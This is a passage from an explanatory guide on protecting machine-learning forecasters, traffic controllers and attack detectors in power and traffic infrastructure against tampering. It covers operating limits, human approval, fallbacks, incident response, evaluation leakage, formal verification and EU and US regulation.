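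Limits can also slow harmful commands. The most dangerous entry point in the inventory was the function that disconnects customers remotely. If a separate device between the head-end system and the meters lets through only 50 disconnections an hour, an intruder could cut off 1,200 homes in a day, about 3 MW at peak, instead of 100,000 homes at once. A limit inside the head-end system would be much weaker, because an intruder who controlled that system could remove it.

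### When should a person approve the model's decisions?

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of systems when no person takes part in the decisions. A person may know about a broken heating plant that is missing from the model's data. Making decisions also keeps staff in practice for an emergency.

An operator can approve a model's decisions only if there is time to check them. If a learned controller at each of the city's 200 junctions picks a stage every ten seconds, together they make 1,200 decisions a minute. That is too many for anyone to check, so traffic signals need automatic limits. The day-ahead forecast arrives once a day, so an operator can easily spend ten minutes checking it.

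Even when decisions can wait for human approval, there may be too many to review. If a control room receives 200 alarms a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours, longer than a normal shift. Staff will then start to approve without looking. It is better to ask for approval only when the learned forecast reaches its limit. If that happens 12 times a year, an operator can investigate each case properly.

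The operator also needs information from outside the model. An operator who sees only the forecast and the temperature it was based on will probably approve 210 MW at a reported 5 °C, because the forecast fits the temperature. The screen should also show the baseline and a reading from the utility's own thermometer. CISA suggests training staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors and even their own senses.

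Loss of skill is harder to fix. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that if employers assume permanent automation is near, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave fewer chances to intervene in real time. Both are forecasts, but a utility can guard against the danger cheaply by having its operators do their planning without the model one day a month.

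Human approval is worth requiring for rare, slow and serious decisions, such as disconnecting a district. For fast decisions, people do more good by setting the model's limits in advance and practising how to operate without it.

### Keeping a fallback that works

A fallback is a simpler way, automatic or manual, to run a service when staff distrust the model or switch it off. The forecaster falls back to the baseline table, and the junctions fall back to fixed timing. CISA advises operators to decide in advance how bad a model's output must be before the system returns to its non-AI method.

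That threshold should depend on how much worse the fallback is. Using the table instead of the learned forecaster requires 2.5 MW more reserve, which costs about £500 a day at the rate above, so the city can switch the forecaster off at the first serious doubt. In the junction example, fixed timing raised the average wait from 20 to 35 seconds. Frequent false alarms would annoy drivers, so the threshold there should be higher.

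Hidden dependencies can make a fallback useless. In its "CI Fortify" guidance of May 2026, CISA asks operators to prepare to run in isolation for weeks or months, Cybersecurity Dive reports. It also asks them to assume that the internet, telephone networks and vendors will be unreliable and that attackers will have some access to the OT network. In that situation, the example city would lose both weather services, so it needs its own thermometers and a printed copy of the table.

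Recovery can have the same weakness. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell, gives the example of a recovery procedure that needs a licensing server the crisis has made unreachable. Operators usually find such problems only by running a drill, and CISA recommends drills as well as written plans.

### What small utilities can afford

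A small water or power company may have 20-year-old equipment and no security specialist. NCSC advises operators to treat devices without security updates as untrusted and never to use them to enforce security. Segmentation can protect such devices for a while, but NCSC wants operators to set a date for replacing them. The US agencies see normal replacement as the time to buy equipment that can sign messages and keep logs, and supplier contracts can require both.

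Until then, cheaper versions of the main measures give part of the protection.

| Measure | Full version | Cheaper version | What the cheaper version gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward transfer | Data diode and copied archive | Scheduled outward transfers through an up-to-date firewall | A mistake in the settings could open a way back |
| Authentication | Devices that sign every message | A gateway at each site that signs for the old devices | Messages between the gateway and the devices stay unprotected |
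| Vendor access | Guarded computer with recorded sessions | A connection that staff plug in for each visit | A full record of what the vendor did |
| Operating limits | Automatic check of every output | An operator compares the forecast with the printed table each day | Protection between checks |
| Fallback | Automatic change to the simpler method | A manual procedure that staff practise twice a year | Speed |

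A utility with little money should work first on vendor access and the manual fallback. Attackers have repeatedly used exposed remote connections, and manual operation helps whatever the cause of the failure. The utility can buy new signing devices later, unless a single forged command could endanger people.

Small utilities may not get prompt outside help in a large attack. In March 2024, GAO reported that CISA's response service had four employees and five contractors for operational technology, too few to handle significant attacks in several places at once. CISA's regional offices have since lost staff to layoffs and retirements, although Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency has approval to hire 329 people.

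The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, which runs until 10 December 2026, is a project for poorly resourced operators of life-safety services. It is based on the view that good solutions will often lie outside cybersecurity. The float switch on the example city's water tank is one such solution. It costs little, and an intruder can't reach it through the network.

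### Responding to suspected tampering

Suppose the learned forecaster predicts 210 MW for tomorrow evening and the baseline table lists 250 MW. The limit has already raised the figure used for buying power to 232.5 MW, and the operator suspects tampering. The operator's response has five steps.

1. **Switch to the fallback.** The operator uses the table and buys extra reserve. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Critical infrastructure resilience escalated threat navigation initiative* recommends written triggers for isolation and people with authority to order it in advance, so that nobody has to search for a manager at night. The team also blocks the forecaster's connections and the vendor's access. It should cut off more of the network only after asking the engineers what would stop working. The US agencies suggest that an intruder in a safety network may justify a shutdown, while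 a compromised workstation that is already disconnected may not.

2. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone restarts or repairs anything, the team copies the model file, its recent inputs and outputs, the access logs and the training archive to a separate computer. At the smaller Polish heat plant, resetting the controllers erased their logs. If a repair can't wait, somebody should at least photograph the screens and note the time of each action.

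3. **Check independent sensors.** The team compares the recorded inputs with a second weather service and the utility's own instruments. It then runs the saved inputs through an older reference version of the model.

| Inputs | Live model | Reference model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed predicts 5 °C, second service predicts 0 °C | 210 MW | 210 MW | False weather data |
| Both predict 0 °C | 205 MW | 250 MW | Altered model file or poisoned training data |
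| Both predict 0 °C | 250 MW | 250 MW | No sign of tampering; if demand turns out differently, look for a real change or a faulty meter |

   If the live model is at fault but its file still matches the digital fingerprint taken at release, the fault probably entered during training.

4. **Restore a known good model and data.** The team first closes the attacker's way in and changes the passwords, because otherwise the attacker can simply repeat the attack. It then restores a model from before the tampering and the archive from a backup that matches its fingerprints. If somebody began altering the archive six months ago, every version trained since then is suspect. The zero trust guidance recommends regular trial restorations on a separate system and a full backup before and after every change of settings. An older model will have drifted, so its errors may be somewhat larger until the team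 can retrain it on clean data.

5. **Return in stages.** For two weeks, the restored model makes forecasts that nobody uses, and staff compare them with actual demand. They also replay several past evenings near 0 °C, because a poisoned forecaster may look almost right in milder weather. The model then returns to service with a 3 per cent limit for a month, before the city restores the normal limits. If the forecast reaches the tighter limit and staff can't explain why, they go back to the table.

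## Judging whether the protection is good enough

An auditor has to decide whether the tests and safeguards justify relying on a particular model. Vendors often sum up a test in one number, such as "99 per cent detection". That number means little until the auditor knows which attacks the testers tried, which data they used and how often the detector raised false alarms.

### What to ask a supplier for

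| Subject | Question | Convincing answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | What could the test attacker see and change? | A named entry point, such as the weather feed | Random noise |
| Adaptive testing | Did the testers know the defence and try to get around it? | Yes, with separate results for each attack | They reused attacks older than the defence |
| Realistic access | Could an intruder make the same changes? | They altered readings that one stolen account can reach | They edited the model's inputs directly |
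| Physical consequence | What would the equipment have done? | Overloads, shortages or waiting times | Only the model's average error |
| Separate equipment | Does it work at a site that supplied no training data? | Yes, with the failures listed | One dataset, divided in two |
| Retraining | Did they repeat the tests on the retrained model? | Yes, for every version in service | Only for the first version |

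Adaptive testing shows whether a detector catches modified versions of known attacks, but the detector may still miss a new type of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured both on recorded computer-network traffic. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught practically every attack of the types in its training data, even after small deliberate changes to the traffic. When the researchers left one attack type out of training and tested on it, the random forest caught 76 per cent on average, another method that uses decision trees caught 40 per cent, and a neural network caught 26 per cent. The data did not come from a power grid, but the test is easy to repeat, and an auditor should ask for it.

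Tests on separate equipment are harder to get. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 datasets for testing attack detection in industrial systems. Only 15.7 per cent came from working sites, and 8.4 per cent covered an intrusion that moved from the office network into the industrial one, as happened in Poland. None clearly included evidence from field devices such as sensors and breakers. A vendor's second dataset will probably come from another laboratory, so the utility also needs a trial on its own readings.

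### How related records inflate a score

A fair test uses records the model has not learned from. Developers often shuffle their records and hold some back for the test, which works if the records are unrelated. Grid readings are closely related because each one resembles the one before.

An hour-long attack on the example city produces 12 nearly identical records if the detector takes a reading every five minutes. If the developer holds back a random quarter of all records for testing, each test record from that attack will almost certainly have a near-copy in the training data. The detector can then score well by recognising that particular attack, which won't help it detect the next one. Overlapping inputs make this worse. If each input covers an hour and starts five minutes after the previous one, neighbouring inputs share 11 of their 12 readings.

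*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared random splitting with a split that kept each recording whole. Random splitting raised the share of attacks found by one detector from 80.6 to 93.5 per cent. The detector's overall score hardly changed, because it also raised more false alarms, so an auditor should ask about false alarms as well as attacks found. When the inputs included calendar timestamps, the detector found more than 99 per cent of attacks with either split, because it could identify them from the time alone. No split removes this kind of shortcut, so the auditor also needs the list of inputs.

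Choosing the alarm threshold can also cause leakage. If developers try several thresholds on the test data and report the best result, they have used information that nobody would have before an attack. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) classes this as data snooping, along with choosing the model version that performs best on the test period.

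Kampourakis and colleagues recommend splitting the data in time order, with no overlap between the parts. The example city could train its detector on two winters, set the threshold on the third and test on the fourth. It should use only the first two winters to calculate any averages for rescaling, and fix the threshold before anyone looks at the fourth winter's data. A trial on a continuous stream of readings should follow. None of the 18 earlier reviews that Kampourakis and colleagues examined reported one.

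### A test that controlled for leakage

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much a detector's score depends on the way testers divide the data. The detector, a random forest, used network traffic and electrical measurements from 1,529 half-second windows to distinguish normal operation from five kinds of attack. Its score, macro-F1, combines recall and precision for each class. Recall is the share of the class's cases that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its labels for that class that are right.

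F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| How the researchers divided the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next block, eight times | 0.88 on average, from 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Train on the first three quarters, test on the last | 0.80 |

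Keeping blocks of time together removed most of the near-copies and lowered the score by only 0.03. The larger drops came from testing on later data, when conditions had changed. Four other types of model also scored lower, and all five lost between 0.05 and 0.12 when moved from the shuffled test to the repeated time-ordered one. The best four differed by only 0.03 on the time-ordered test, so a buyer who compares one vendor's shuffled score with another's time-ordered score is mostly comparing test methods.

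Even the lower scores may overstate how well the detector works. The dataset's creators recorded each kind of attack in a separate session, and two of the most influential inputs were the number and total size of network packets, so the model may partly have learned to tell the sessions apart. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit.

They then let an attacker adapt to the detector. Small changes to the electrical inputs cut the score from 0.96 to 0.67, and also changing the network inputs cut it to 0.34. A real intruder could hardly edit those inputs so freely, so the researchers repeated the attack on a simulated 14-bus grid and allowed only readings that satisfied its simplified power-flow equations. With some lines unmetered, the detector found only 26 per cent of the false data. Training it on such attacks raised this to 53 per cent.

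A third test used real control traffic from substations. The detector found 98 per cent of attacks that blocked reports and 87 per cent of those that replayed old messages, but only 11 to 35 per cent of three kinds that changed or faked values. Its inputs included details such as each message's type and timing but not the values the message carried, so a better algorithm using the same inputs would have the same problem.

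The results also show why testing on a small grid is not enough. In the simulations, an attacker shifted one estimated voltage angle by 0.02 degrees at a time. A detector that measured the estimate's distance from normal grid states caught every such attack on the 14-bus grid but only 48 per cent on a 118-bus grid. A detector that looked for sudden changes caught 10 per cent on the smaller grid and 14 per cent on the larger one. The study had no system that combined real network traffic with a realistic grid, and it included no attack designed specifically against the better detector.

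### How many alarms will be real?

Suppose the example city's detector makes one check every five minutes, or 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 checks a year. If it wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal checks, staff will get about 105 false alarms a year. Suppose also that one attack a year affects a single check, and that the detector has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are real is

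0.95 / (0.95 + 105) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The detector may still be worth having, because two false alarms a week, at ten minutes each, take about 18 hours of staff time a year. But if every alarm automatically disconnected a substation, the city would have 105 needless disconnections for each real attack. The city would get about 2,500 false alarms a year, or seven a day, at the false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent in the substation test by Hoque and colleagues. The researchers warn that staff would tire of alarms at that rate.

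One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. This rule will miss any attack that lasts for a single check, and will catch one that lasts for two checks with a probability of 0.95², or 90 per cent. If false alarms occur independently, two in a row will happen only 105,120 × 0.001² ≈ 0.1 times a year.

False alarms are seldom independent, however, because a storm or a stuck sensor can cause several in a row. Suppose each one has a 30 per cent chance of being followed by another at the next check. The 105 false alarms then form about 74 episodes, 22 of which last for at least two checks.

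Independent confirmation works better in that case. Suppose a meter on a separate network stores its readings, and an operator can compare them with the suspect ones in ten minutes. Suppose also that this comparison confirms 90 per cent of the real attacks the detector catches and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false alarms.

| Rule for acting | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
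|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 105 | 95% | 0.9% | None |
| Two in a row, false alarms independent | 0.1 | 90% if it lasts two checks | 90% | 5 minutes |
| Two in a row, false alarms clustered | 22 | 90% if it lasts two checks | 4% | 5 minutes |
| One alarm and independent confirmation | 1 | 86% | 45% | 10 minutes |

The auditor should therefore ask for the dates and times of false alarms as well as their number. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for tomorrow's forecast, but a false breaker command would do its damage in that time. A sensible compromise is to let a single alarm trigger a cheap, reversible step, such as buying extra reserve, and to require confirmation before anything that cuts off customers.

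The test also has to be large enough to support the claimed rates. If a tester sees no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A claimed false-alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 normal checks without an alarm, and a claimed detection rate of at least 95 per cent needs about 60 attacks without a miss. Twelve records from the same attack count as one trial. At one check every five minutes, 3,000 checks take about ten and a half days, but results from ten days in July are weak evidence of how the system will perform in January.

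### What a mathematical proof can add

Testing can miss a harmful input, no matter how many inputs a tester tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen range. It works best on small neural networks.

Suppose the example city's forecaster also has to allow for air conditioning:

forecast in MW = 130 + 8 × max(0, 15 − T) + 5 × max(0, T − 22)

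T is the temperature in °C. Each "max" term is one artificial neuron, whose output is zero unless its input is positive. The city wants proof that the forecast stays below 300 MW for every temperature from −5 to 35 °C.

A quick method takes the highest value of each neuron separately. The first can reach 20 and the second 13, so the forecast cannot exceed 130 + 160 + 65 = 355 MW. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the property. An exact method accounts for which neurons are active at each temperature. Below 15 °C, only the first is active and the forecast peaks at 290 MW. Above 22 °C, only the second is active and the forecast peaks at 195 MW. Between those temperatures, the forecast is always 130 MW. Because the two neurons are never active together, the highest possible forecast is 290 MW, which proves the property.

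Two neurons give at most four combinations to check, but 50 give about a million billion. Verification software can rule out most combinations without checking each one, though the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

The same reasoning can prove that a temperature error of 0.5 °C never changes this forecast by more than 4 MW. An engineer might also try to prove that a voltage controller never raises the voltage when every reading is already above 105 per cent of normal, or that a small network for sorting grid states into safe and unsafe never labels a state in a known danger zone as safe.

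Such a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. If an attacker poisons the training data so that the 8 in the formula becomes a 5, the forecast still stays below 300 MW, and a temperature error now moves it by only 2.5 MW. The poisoned model passes both proofs, but its forecast on a freezing evening is 45 MW too low. A proof also can't show that the thermometer is right, that the equations describe the real grid, or that the device runs the version the engineers verified. The engineers have to repeat the proof each time they retrain the model.

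A fixed limit outside the model can keep a forecast below 300 MW without any proof about the model itself. Verification is worth doing mainly for properties that a simple limit can't enforce, such as the direction in which a controller responds.

### EU rules for AI in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, including protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. None of those duties binds grid or traffic operators yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 (National Law Review) to 2 December 2027. Organisations that supply or use AI must already help their staff learn about it.

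A system already in service by December 2027 will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company could therefore keep an older model outside the rules for years, but a city's own traffic control system would have to meet the 2030 deadline.

The duties cover AI in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, but only if the AI is a safety component. Under the amended definition, AI is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, apply the idea to specific examples.

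| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic but doesn't change the signals directly | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision | No |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Monitors the grid's networks solely for cyberattacks | No |

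The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the forecasting system and harm. By the same reasoning, the high-risk duties would not apply to the example city's demand forecaster, even though a 40 MW error could leave the city short of power. The draft also limits the duties to operators that a national government has formally identified as critical, so they may not cover a small town's signals.

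The classification of traffic signals also remains somewhat uncertain. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) predates the July amendment, which excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation unrelated to safety but includes any whose failure would endanger people. A supplier might argue that a controller behind a conflict monitor only shortens queues, while a regulator could argue that its failure would strand ambulances. The guidelines are explicitly non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

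### Other duties and voluntary standards

Cybersecurity law already applies to many of the same operators. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which takes effect through national laws, requires most medium and large energy, water and transport operators to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours, so a poisoned forecast that nobody detects will go unreported.

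Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A buyer should check that the manufacturer's assessment covered poisoning and evasion as well as ordinary software flaws.

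In North America, the binding security rules for the grid are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the United States, the federal energy regulator approves them and can enforce them with fines. They cover access, changes to equipment, suppliers and recovery on the high-voltage grid, but largely leave out local distribution networks. They also focus on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A day-ahead forecaster may well fall outside that group, although a wrong forecast could cause a shortage the next evening.

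| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding on critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Most forecasts; operators not identified as critical |
| NIS2 Directive | Binding through national laws | Sets no specific tests for learned models |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duty in force; main duties from December 2027 | Covers the product, not the utility's own training archive |
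| NERC CIP standards | Binding on the high-voltage grid | Local networks and slower effects |
| IEC 62443, for industrial security | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Not specific to learned models |
| ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI | Voluntary | Certifies an organisation's procedures, not a model's resistance to attack |
| ETSI EN 304 223, for AI security | Voluntary | General requirements, with no limits for grid or traffic equipment |
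| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | No pass mark |

Pendleton and colleagues argue that few guardrails have emerged to manage the most acute risks of AI in US infrastructure. That fairly describes both US and European law on the models covered here. The EU's July amendment lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until those standards are ready, a utility can make a voluntary standard binding on its supplier by writing it into the contract, along with the tests it wants.

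### When to deploy, restrict or refuse

The auditor should first assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask what harm could follow. If that harm would be unacceptable, the protection is not good enough, even if the model scores well on tests.

| Criterion | Deploy | Restrict | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst output | Reserve and independent safety devices absorb it | They absorb it only with tight limits or human approval | It could injure people or cut off a district before anyone can act |
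| Attack tests | Adaptive, time-ordered and on the operator's own data | Sound tests, but only at another site | Shuffled data only, or the supplier forbids testing |
| False alarms | Staff have time to check each one, in every season | Rate known for part of the year | Unconfirmed alarms would trigger serious action |
| Retraining | Each version passes the tests before use | The operator freezes the version | The supplier can change the model without notice |
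| Fallback | Staff have run the service on it in a drill | It exists on paper | None |

The row with the weakest result determines the overall decision. "Restrict" can mean that the model only advises staff, works within narrower limits or controls only a few sites while the operator collects the missing evidence. A restriction needs an end date, or it will gradually become full deployment without the tests.

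In the example city, the demand forecaster could go into service with its 7 per cent lower limit, as long as each monthly version passes its tests. That limit keeps the worst shortage on an ordinary day within the reserve. The learned junction controller should run at only a few junctions, with the conflict monitor and the switch to fixed timing in place, until it has operated through a winter, when evenings are dark and lenses get dirty.

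A learned detector of false grid data should only raise alarms, because even a good detector's alarms may be false far more often than true. The city should refuse any model that can remotely disconnect customers on its own, unless a separate device limits how many it can disconnect.

Approval should lapse after a year, or sooner if the supplier changes the model's design or the model gets a new data source or more control over equipment. The auditor then repeats the tests with that year's readings and any attack methods published since the last audit.
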